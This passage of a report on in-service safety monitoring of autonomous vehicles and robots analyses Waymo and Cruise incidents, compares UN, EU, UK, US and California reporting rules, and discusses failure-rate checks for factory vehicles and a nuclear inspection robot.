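Both statements can be true. At Austin's old rate, there was only a 5% chance of two school weeks passing without a violation, so a clean record since March would be good evidence that something improved. But it would be evidence for whatever Waymo changed later, not for the November 2025 fix. Citations also undercount violations, since the event that Waymo lists as the first did not lead to a citation.

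### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of freeway closures and its response to them. This chronology is from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

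On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger, Elliot Slade, wrote that his car sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. He also posted a video showing that a remote operator had taken over the car before this began, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

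Both times, containment came within a day of the main cluster. The April correction was too narrow. It dealt with planned closures that cars had failed to recognise, but would not necessarily stop a car from driving between cones to avoid something else. In May the committee set a stricter condition, requiring engineers to identify and address the root causes before freeway driving resumed.

Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also made more remote assistance available in these zones. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that freeway rides returned from late July, starting in Phoenix.

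This correction also failed. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway. The state then banned the cars from its freeways until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other cities. It filed another recall for closed lanes but was still working on a remedy, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports.

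A large amount of driving does not guarantee a good test of such a fix. In May Waymo said that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure is not limited to freeways, where mistakes happen at higher speed and beside unprotected workers, so dividing seven entries on one day by it to get 0.07% does not give a freeway failure rate. Also, if 50 cars pass the same closure in one night, they test the software on only one layout of cones.

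Exposure is better measured by the number of different closures the cars meet. Suppose the fleet meets 20 new freeway closures a night and the software mishandles one in 500. The cars would then enter a closed lane about once every 25 nights, and the fleet would have a 57% chance of going two weeks without an entry. To show that the software mishandles fewer than one closure in 500, Waymo would need 1,500 closures without an entry, or 75 nights of driving at that rate. Some of these could be recorded closures or closures staged on a test track, as long as they differ from the ones engineers used to develop the fix.

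### Flooded roads and police officers

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

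The failed assumption was that slowing down is a sufficient response to floodwater. Better detection alone would not have helped, because the car had detected the water. Waymo's interim measure narrowed the operational design domain, which introduced another assumption, that weather data and maps would show where flooding was likely. A month later, cars in Atlanta met floodwater again. One needed recovery, and Waymo said a handful of others were held up for a time, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities.

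An interim restriction is a reasonable way to contain a problem, but it does not correct the fault. Waymo's software still slowed vehicles where it should have stopped them, and this could happen again in any flood outside the excluded times and places. NHTSA told Waymo that its recall report did not describe the remedy and that the company had to file an amended report.

Interference with police and other emergency workers is harder to trace to a single fault. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software over intersections where a person directs traffic, after a collision involving an officer who was doing so. It had installed an update earlier that month. An officer's signals can override a green light or a lane marking, so the relevant assumption is that a car recognises them and gives them priority. Stopped cars can also obstruct emergency workers, even if they break no traffic rule.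 SFist reported that disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to severe congestion during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked state regulators for rules on robotaxis during large events and emergencies.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

An earlier case shows how misinterpreting a crash can cause further harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

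The software classified the impact as a collision from the side. It was programmed to pull over after that type of collision so that the car would not block traffic, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 6 m. The right response to running over a person would have been to stay where it was. Pulling over is a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre after a minor scrape, but it was safe only if the software had correctly identified what the car had hit and where that person or object was now. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month and changed how they respond to a collision.

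The day after the dragging, Cruise staff played video of it to regulators but did not point out what the car had done after the first impact, and the company's written report to NHTSA left this out. On 24 October California suspended the company's driverless permits. The state's vehicle department said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology (Dnistran, 2023, *California Suspends GM’s Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks*). The department set no end date for the suspension in its statement, which Automotive Fleet reproduces.

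Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report. These sums were small for a company on which GM had spent billions, and losing its permits and regulators' trust did Cruise far more harm. Cruise never returned to driverless service, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expansion, so the collision was probably not the only cause.

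Investigators now also examine how an autonomous vehicle behaves after an impact. According to Education Week, NHTSA is doing so in its investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

### What the indicators caught and missed

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to containment | Did the first fix hold? | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
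| School buses, 2025 | Unclear; Waymo's monitoring and a news report both identified an event on 22 September | No restriction in the recall report; fix on every car after 56 days | Violations continued, at least one with a different cause | Waiting for a school bus always takes priority |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Not stated for April; in May, Waymo's review and a passenger's video came within a day of each other | One day after each main cluster | No, and neither did the second | Cars recognise closures and put them ahead of other hazards |
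| Flooded roads, 2026 | Not stated; Waymo acted the same day | Same day | No, cars met floodwater a month later | Slowing down is enough |
| Officers directing traffic, 2026 | Not stated; the recall followed a collision | Not stated; update installed in November | Too early to tell | Cars recognise an officer's signals and obey them |
| Cruise, 2023 | Obvious at the scene; Cruise's video showed the dragging | 22 days, by order of the state | Never tested in driverless service | The car can tell what it has hit |

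Waymo's indicators partly worked. A rising rate of passed buses led its engineers to the cause within weeks, and the company reacted quickly to the clusters on freeways. The indicators were less effective when a car acted on wrong information. If the car has the answer "No" on record, its log shows a routine drive past a parked bus. The district found such events because its cameras, like the ceiling cameras in the warehouse, did not depend on the machine's own assessment.

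Several of the failures also came from the way the software ranked two reasonable aims. Making way for a bus and avoiding a hazard on the freeway are both sensible, and each feature could pass a test on its own. The warehouse operator could look for such conflicts in advance by listing every rule that can make a stopped robot move again, then checking what the robot would do under each rule with a person in front of it.

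These cases cannot show how often monitoring works. They are public because a regulator or passenger drew attention to them, a camera recorded them, or the company filed a recall. A company that finds a fault in its own data and corrects it before anything happens has little reason to publicize the fault. The table therefore probably makes indicators look worse than they are. It probably does the same to first fixes, because a fix that fails attracts new reports. Waymo appears most often partly because it runs a large fleet and files detailed recall reports, so the number of rows cannot be used to judge whether its cars are worse than its competitors'.

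### Failures that affect many machines at once

Autonomous cars entered closed lanes five times in Phoenix on one day and seven times in the Bay Area on another. These failures are probably correlated, because the cars run the same software, and if one misreads a layout of cones, the next probably will too.

If each of the 100 warehouse robots has a 1% chance each day of breaking down on an escape route, independently of the others, an average of one robot does so each day, and ten or more would do so on the same day less than once in ten million days. If instead a shared fault, such as a bad map update, stops all 100 robots on 1% of days, the average is still one a day, but every escape route is at risk at once about every 100 days. The monthly average alone does not distinguish these two cases, so the operator also needs to track the largest number of robots affected at once.

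Correlated failures can also overwhelm remote operators. If two operators each take two minutes per call, a single stopped robot gets help almost immediately, but if 100 robots call at once, the last waits about 100 minutes. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights. The company said afterwards that its cars could cross such junctions by themselves but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of these requests caused delays. In Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in a single incident, and stopping is a much poorer fallback when so many cars do it at once.

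The response should also depend on whether the fault is confined to one robot or shared through software. If a robot's brakes are worn, the operator can withdraw that robot and leave the rest running. If two robots make the same mistake in the same place, the operator should restrict every robot with that software before another one gets there. A staged release offers limited protection, because the first ten robots to receive the software may not meet the condition that triggers the fault. But a shared fault is easier to reproduce than one caused by a worn part, and one update can correct it in every robot.

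Clusters also affect how failures should be counted. An analyst should count the seven entries of 18 May by closure to estimate how often the fault arises, and by car to estimate how many passengers and road workers it endangered.

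## Reporting to authorities and keeping approval on the road

NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo's school-bus violations because of a news report. The agency's crash-reporting order had not covered the violations because the cars had not hit anyone. Authorities depend on manufacturers for much of what they learn about a vehicle in service, so the wording of a reporting rule affects which problems they hear about in time. For automated vehicles, the manufacturer's duty to monitor its vehicles in use and report specified occurrences to the authorities is called in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR).

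### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems (ADS). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The two sets have largely the same technical content but differ in legal force.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries grant type approvals and recognise each other's. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)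 explains that each country in the 1998 agreement starts its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR. A country that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, made up of the responsibilities, procedures and records it uses to control risk from design to service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, describes periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. An auditor of the warehouse fleet might pick the last five times that close stops reached their trigger and ask who received each alarm, what they decided and how long it took. A manufacturer with a well-tested vehicle could still fail the audit if nobody was responsible for the alarms.

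The manufacturer also submits a safety case to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Each feature needs its own case, as Consumer Reports points out, so evidence for a motorway feature does not cover a parking feature in the same car. The authority can review the documents on the safety management system, evaluate the case and run tests to confirm parts of it.

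The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, complains that the rules for simulation extend to the qualifications of individual staff. That is unusually detailed for a regulation that otherwise lets the manufacturer choose its methods, though a safety case that relies on a simulator depends on the people who built it.

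### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027, not in July 2026 as is sometimes stated, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent those countries a notice that still describes the text as a draft and gives them six months to object. If too few do so to block it, the regulation will become law under the agreement and enter into force on the same day. It will not then apply in countries that have objected or have said they are not ready to begin.

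People use "adopted" for both the forum's vote in June and this later legal step, which probably causes the confusion. In autumn 2026, no manufacturer could yet hold an approval under Regulation No. 185. The June vote was enough to establish GTR No. 26, but a manufacturer has no duties under it until a country writes them into its own law.

### What a manufacturer has to report

Consumer Reports outlines three kinds of report in the draft GTR. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of a critical occurrence, sends a short-term report on critical and significant occurrences, and reports periodically on wider trends. The notification lets the authority act before anyone knows the cause, and the short-term report can explain the cause and the remedy. Periodic reports can show slow changes that don't show up in any single event. For the warehouse fleet, the equivalents might be a phone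 call on the day of an injury, a report on its cause a few weeks later, and yearly figures for close stops and robot-hours.

An annex sets the thresholds for critical and significant occurrences. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, these thresholds include an injury that needs "medical attention" and damage that leaves a vehicle needing a tow. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a guidance document, drafted alongside the rules, that gives templates for the reports and explains the thresholds for critical occurrences. The guidance cannot create new obligations, but engineers will probably consult it when deciding whether an event meets a threshold.

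Some reportable occurrences do not involve a collision, such as a performance issue that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal to explain such an issue as a deviation, degradation or limitation that affects the system's ability to drive within its declared operational design domain (ODD). The proposal would also delete a reference to identified reductions in safety margins.

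That deletion could weaken early warning. Suppose worn brakes lengthen a warehouse robot's stopping distance from 0.75 m to 0.94 m. The robot still detects people and stops for them, so its operator could argue that its ability to do the task is unaffected. That argument would be harder to make if the guidance kept its reference to safety margins. The proposal would change only the guidance, not the duty in the regulation, but the guidance influences how manufacturers read that duty.

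Maintenance and repair problems are also reportable. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to change one case in the guidance from hardware that does not meet its safety specification to a failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions. The two overlap only partly, because a workshop can follow the instructions exactly and still fit a defective sensor.

Which authority may act on a report matters because a car approved in one country can drive in another. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the provision on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that merely accept an approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority that granted the approval, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Under the 1958 agreement, an authority that finds that vehicles do not match their approval informs the granting authority, which must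 then ensure that the manufacturer corrects them. A country where a fault appears can still enforce its own traffic law, but it may therefore have to wait for another country to deal with the cause.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. They define in-service monitoring as data that the manufacturer collects, together with data from other sources, to get evidence of safety in the field. The manufacturer then demonstrates that safety through in-service reporting. Including other sources is useful, since a school district's bus cameras recorded violations that Waymo's cars treated as normal driving.

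The EU and UN rules also use different human drivers as the benchmark for automated vehicles. Under the EU regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. For a robotaxi, an analyst could estimate that benchmark from the crash records of human-driven taxis on the same streets. The draft UN GTR sets the standard at the level of a "competent and careful human driver", for whom no separate crash rate exists.

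Until 2026, the EU scheme limited each manufacturer to 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type a year. Such a small fleet produces evidence slowly. If 1,500 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they cover about 55 million miles a year and take five years to reach the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for fatal crashes.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) made it possible to approve valet parking systems in unlimited numbers. A car that parks itself may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer writes an operating manual that names who is responsible for each task, says what to do in an unexpected incident, and includes a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. So before the owner of a car park moves a ramp or opens another floor, someone has to check whether the system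 can still drive there safely.

The amendment also covers cases where several companies each hold part of the data. The manufacturer must arrange, for instance through contracts, for its suppliers and the organisations that deploy the system to meet the relevant parts of its safety management system. For valet parking, the manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance, even if another company runs the car park.

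Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly makes one company, the authorised self-driving entity, answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives. The transport secretary must monitor how these vehicles perform on the road and publish a report every year. If a vehicle falls short, the secretary can order the company to put things right, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame.

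Those powers are broad, but the Act leaves much of the detail on reporting to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, now requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the current version, which dates from April 2025.

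If a crash involves a car with an ADS, the company has five calendar days to report it in any of these cases:

- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment;
- an airbag deploys;
- the crash involves a strike of a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- a vehicle needs a tow.

Other crashes with property damage go into a report due on the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck the other vehicle or object. In every case, the system must have been active during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The time limit runs from when the company hears of an alleged crash, even from a news story, so a company cannot delay a report until it has finished its own investigation.

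The rule on property damage is new, and it excludes many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. If a company used to report 100 crashes a month and 20 were of this kind, its count would fall to 80 under the new rule even though its cars drove no differently. An analyst comparing 2024 with 2026 should first remove such crashes from the older data.

A more serious gap is that the order requires reports only when there is a physical impact. A car that passes a school bus or enters a closed freeway lane need not be reported if it hits nothing and causes no other vehicle to hit anything. Manufacturers must still report safety defects under a separate law, but only once they have recognised them as defects. When NHTSA invited comments in 2026, it declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to the burden. If the warehouse fleet reported injuries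 on similar terms, the authority would learn of about three injuries in four years at the claimed limit, and of none of the 73 close stops each year.

NHTSA also declined to collect mileage. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can request mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for a single alarming event, such as a car dragging a pedestrian, which warrants follow-up however far the fleet has driven. But if a company's reports double in a year, the agency first has to find out whether the company's mileage doubled too.

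The order may become permanent, since NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety management systems, safety cases and continuous safety monitoring among the possible chapters, with comments open until July 2027.

### California's notices of noncompliance

California can record some of the failures that the federal order omits. A traffic ticket normally goes to a driver, so police had no obvious person to cite when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. Since 1 July 2026, under Assembly Bill 1777, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass it on to the state's vehicle department within 72 hours.

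The notice can apply without a crash, so it could cover a car that passes a school bus or drives into a closed lane. An officer must see the violation, so the number of notices depends on where the police are looking. If a city assigns officers to watch robotaxis outside schools, the number may rise even if the cars are improving.

The department can restrict or suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. It does not have to wait for a pattern to emerge.

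### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act has its own reporting rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. These include a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

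The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. A provider that updates its software immediately after an accident could break this rule, even if it means well.

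The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI in vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, such as cars and lorries, from most of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 72 and 73. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. But AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic can count as high-risk. If faulty traffic lights contributed to a robotaxi crash, the supplier of the lights might have to report under the AI Act, while the car's manufacturer reported under vehicle law.

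The table compares the event reports under the UN rules, the American ones and Article 73.

| Rule | What triggers a report | How fast | Exposure data | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Critical and significant occurrences | Prompt notification if critical, then a short-term report | Separate periodic reports cover wider trends | Act on the approval if it granted it; under the GTR, national law decides |
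| US order, severe crashes | Death, hospital treatment, airbag, vulnerable road user, or tow | Five calendar days | None | Investigate, demand more data and seek a recall |
| US order, other crashes | Property damage that meets the conditions above | 15th of the following month | None | The same |
| California's notices | An officer sees a traffic violation | 72 hours | None | Restrict or suspend the permit |
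| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in the gravest cases | None | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall |

### Who should judge the safety case

In February 2026 NHTSA received comments on the draft GTR from Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. Both supported much of the draft but pointed out that it gives no way to measure whether a system drives as well as a competent and careful human. They disagreed about who should decide whether a vehicle is safe enough.

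Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to evaluate safety cases itself or require an independent expert to do so. Otherwise, it argues, safety cases may become "unreviewed self-attestations", and the decision to put a vehicle on public roads would rest with the manufacturer alone. It also wants vehicles to keep meeting the existing federal safety standards, so that a claim of overall safety cannot replace them.

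The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the GTR but opposes using it to weaken self-certification. American law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicle complies. In the Alliance's view, even with a third-party reviewer, rules about a company's internal processes would not set a minimum level of safety, and their outcome would depend on the judgement of the people involved.

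The Alliance is right that reviewing a safety case involves judgement, and a reviewer's opinion may predict accidents no better than the confidence scores that Graydon and Holloway examined. But self-certification also relies on judgement, by someone who works for the company that wants to sell the vehicle. An outside reviewer can at least check facts, such as whether a test used the current software or whether a threshold matches the approved risk. The Cruise case also supports outside review, because a company that leaves the dragging of a pedestrian out of a crash report might leave an unfavourable result out of a safety case.

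NHTSA has rejected independent verification of crash reports because it wants them while the evidence is fresh, and verification would delay them. It also compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. The need for speed is a good reason to accept a crash report unverified at first, but it does not apply to a safety case, which the company writes before the vehicle enters service and which a reviewer can study without delaying an urgent warning.

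The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objects to the draft's absolute rules, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". No vehicle can guarantee that, because a sensor may fail or become covered. The Alliance would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. That standard is easier to meet but harder to enforce after a single crash, since one crash rarely shows that the overall risk was unreasonable.

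The Alliance's objection to the rule on behaviour after a collision is weaker. The draft requires the vehicle to stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move, and the Alliance replies that help may take a long time to arrive in some places. A car stopped on a railway crossing would need an exception, but the Cruise collision shows why staying put is the better default.

### Reporting burden and public access

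The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that companies would have to report the same crash through several American systems and again under the GTR. It also considers the draft's thresholds too low, because "medical attention" might cover someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and a minor knock to a sensor may mean an automated car needs a tow. It recommends the thresholds in NHTSA's order instead.

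This would make a difference for injuries, because the five-day rule in NHTSA's order covers an injury crash only if someone is taken to hospital or another trigger applies. It would not solve the problem with towing, since a tow already triggers a five-day report for automated cars. The complaint about duplication is stronger. Authorities could agree on a common form so that a company enters the facts of a crash only once.

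NHTSA estimates that companies spend two hours on each report and 19,208 hours a year in total, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The total equals roughly ten full-time jobs across the industry, or an average of about 175 hours a year for each of the 110 companies. It covers crashes involving driver-assistance systems as well as automated driving systems. The Alliance and the Texas transport department questioned the estimates, but NHTSA kept them. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be small for an industry of this size, though the burden would be greater for a start-up with a few test cars than for a large manufacturer.

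A company that runs its own robotaxis needs to track their mileage to maintain them, so reporting one monthly total per city would take far less effort than filing crash reports. These totals would also let outsiders calculate crash rates for every company. Reporting near misses would take more work, because companies would first have to agree on what counts as one.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, with personal details and some business information removed. It says the law bars it from sharing the removed parts even with state governments. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep the right to collect safety data themselves, so that federal rules set a minimum and not a limit. NHTSA wants to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state laws. In a Consumer Reports survey from January 2026, 89% of American adults said companies should have to tell regulators about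 collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. The result does not settle how much of that reporting should be public.

Publishing everything could also backfire. If one company records every near miss and another hardly looks for them, the first will appear more dangerous. Companies would then have a reason to define near misses narrowly. A sensible compromise would be for companies to publish crash counts with mileage and give authorities the details of near misses in confidence until all companies count them the same way.

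### What authorities still have to work out

The CERTAIN research project judged in 2026 that in-use assessment is not yet operational. Follow-up work on the UN rules also suggests this. On 15 October experts held the first of a series of workshops on how to apply Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission had already proposed amendments to the provisions on safety management and ISMR, and Britain had listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack assessment instructions. Without such instructions, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same manufacturer, although each would have to recognise the other's approval.

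It is also unsettled who reports when one company makes the ADS and another makes the vehicle. British officials have set out how an authority might approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every car model. But GlobalAutoRegs notes that separate approval could leave legal responsibility unclear, and that one company might withhold information from the other. For example, if a braking fault appeared in only one model, the ADS supplier might see the late stops in its data while the vehicle manufacturer held the brake records.

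In an end-to-end system, a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. Japan has raised the concern that engineers may be unable to find the root cause of an accident involving such a system, or to reproduce the accident. A manufacturer could then notify the authority on time but have little to put in the later report that is supposed to explain the accident.

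Authorities also need leading indicators that mean the same thing for every manufacturer. In October the European Commission presented tests of several candidates on SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of ordinary American drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, these indicators would rank the crash as more dangerous 88% and 83% of the time, respectively. An authority would still have to choose a threshold, and as with runtime monitors, most of the alarms would probably be false. The results also come from human drivers, and an automated car that routinely follows others more closely because it reacts faster could often set off a distance alarm without being more likely to crash.

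## Applying the procedure in factories, warehouses, mines and ships

Most public evidence on autonomous machines in service comes from road vehicles, because regulators make companies report crashes. Industrial machines need the same monitoring, records and change control, but they work under different conditions.

Fleets are usually small, and a nuclear site may have only one inspection robot. A mine with 20 autonomous trucks, each running 20 hours a day, accumulates 146,000 truck-hours a year. By the rule of three, it would need about 20 years without an injury to support a claim of fewer than one injury per million truck-hours.

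Each site also has its own layout. A robotaxi drives through thousands of junctions, while a warehouse robot passes the same few dozen corners every day. A dangerous corner in a warehouse therefore shows up quickly, but the same robots in another building may never encounter one like it.

The people near the machines are mostly workers. Their employer can train them, keep them out of an area and ask them afterwards what happened, none of which works with pedestrians. Workers also spend whole shifts beside the machines and get used to them, which is how practical drift starts.

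Many factory vehicles have a safety-rated laser scanner that stops them whenever anything enters a fixed zone ahead. The scanner works separately from any AI, so a neural network that confuses a person with a pallet cannot prevent the stop. The warehouse robots in the running example rely on a network to recognise people, so their safety case is harder to keep valid. Even a laser scanner may miss an arm or a ladder if it sweeps only one horizontal plane near the floor.

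### Who holds the data and who can act

Waymo builds its driving system, runs its cars and holds nearly all the records. On an industrial site, three parties usually share this work: the manufacturer, the integrator who fits the machines to the site, and the site operator, who is often also the employer.

| Party | What it typically holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Source code, training data, fault reports from other sites | Software and hardware design |
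| Integrator | Scanner zones, speed limits, maps, acceptance tests | Routes and settings |
| Site operator | First-aid records, staffing, floor condition, ceiling-camera images | Walkways, training, and whether the robots run at all |

Suppose close stops rise near the new dock door. The operator knows when the door was first opened, the integrator knows that the scanner settings assumed a wall there, and the manufacturer can see that the scanners' signal quality drops every morning. Each has a third of the explanation, so the contract should settle in advance:

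- how soon the site operator gets the complete recordings of an incident, in a format it can read;
- who may stop the fleet, and who must agree before it restarts;
- how quickly the manufacturer warns every site about a safety fault found at one of them;
- who approves software updates, and which changes to the building the operator must announce beforehand;
- who keeps the safety case up to date, and who receives the records if one of the companies closes.

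Manufacturers often resist the third point because they may not want to reveal one customer's problems to another. A notice would need to give only the fault, the software version and the robot-hours involved, without naming the site.

### Checking failure rates in automated guided vehicles

Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) carry materials around factories. Their safety cases often rely on failure rates from a handbook or a vendor, which may not suit the plant. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, propose a way to check these rates in service. Their example, from Mälardalen University in Sweden, is an AGV with two laser scanners, a control system and two batteries. The hazard is that it loses the ability to detect obstacles while moving. The method has eight steps:

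1. Draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of component failures that cause the hazard, and calculate the hazard's probability from the handbook rates.
2. Rank the components by how much the hazard's probability would rise if each one failed.
3. Let engineers adjust the ranking.
4. Calculate how high each failure rate could go before the hazard exceeds its limit.
5. Write that maximum into a "safety contract", together with the assumptions behind it.
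6. Link the contract to the claim in the safety case that depends on it.
7. Count failures in service and compare the observed rate with the maximum.
8. If the rate is too high, revise the fault tree and the argument.

The fourth step shows where monitoring is worth the effort. The control system's failure rate could rise to only 8.5 times the handbook figure, while a scanner's could rise about 8,000-fold because the vehicle loses detection only if both scanners fail.

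However, the figures contain a unit error. The column labelled as the probability of failure per hour gives the probability of failure within a year, or 8,760 hours. Jaradat and Punnekkat compare it with the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour in the functional safety standard IEC 61508, so the limit they apply is 8,760 times too strict. As a result, the control system is allowed at most 3.41 × 10⁻¹² failures per hour. One failure in a year of the warehouse fleet's operation would be a rate about 400,000 times that maximum.

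With the units corrected, the maximum is close to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in 10 million hours. A single failure in the fleet's first year would still break the contract, even though a control system exactly at the limit has a 7% chance of producing one. To confirm the rate, the fleet would need 30 million hours without a failure, which takes 41 years. Data from one warehouse can therefore provide evidence against a handbook figure but can hardly ever confirm it. The method also calculates confidence levels, which would be a better basis for the decision than comparing the raw rate with the maximum.

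The fault tree covers broken parts, wiring and batteries. A dust-covered scanner still sends a signal, so it would not count as a failure. Jaradat and Punnekkat present a worked example without plant data and leave validation to future work.

### The nuclear inspection robot

Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the control logic of their radiation-measuring robot mathematically, because designers of a one-robot fleet cannot wait for operating statistics to accumulate. One tool, FDR4, examined all 209 states that the model of the safety controller can reach. It confirmed that the controller never gets stuck and always responds the same way to a given sequence of inputs. A second tool, PRISM, treated the patrol as a chain of random steps. It calculated, for instance, the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, and checked that a critical radiation reading always leads to a stop.

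Abeywickrama and colleagues ran these checks on a model but not on a robot, and they have only proposed the runtime monitors. The lack of monitors matters because PRISM's result depends on numbers that someone has to supply, such as the chance that the robot strays into a forbidden zone on each move. If that chance is set at one in 1,000, a robot that makes four moves a day would need about two years without straying to support the figure.

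The paper is also inconsistent about what the robot should do at a critical dose. In the model, the robot halts on the spot, but Abeywickrama and colleagues later describe the same mode as an immediate withdrawal when they compare the design with principles from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. The proof covers only the halt. Halting leaves the electronics in strong radiation and may require a person to go in and fetch the robot, so the site operator should decide which behaviour it wants before relying on the proof.

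### Haul trucks in mines

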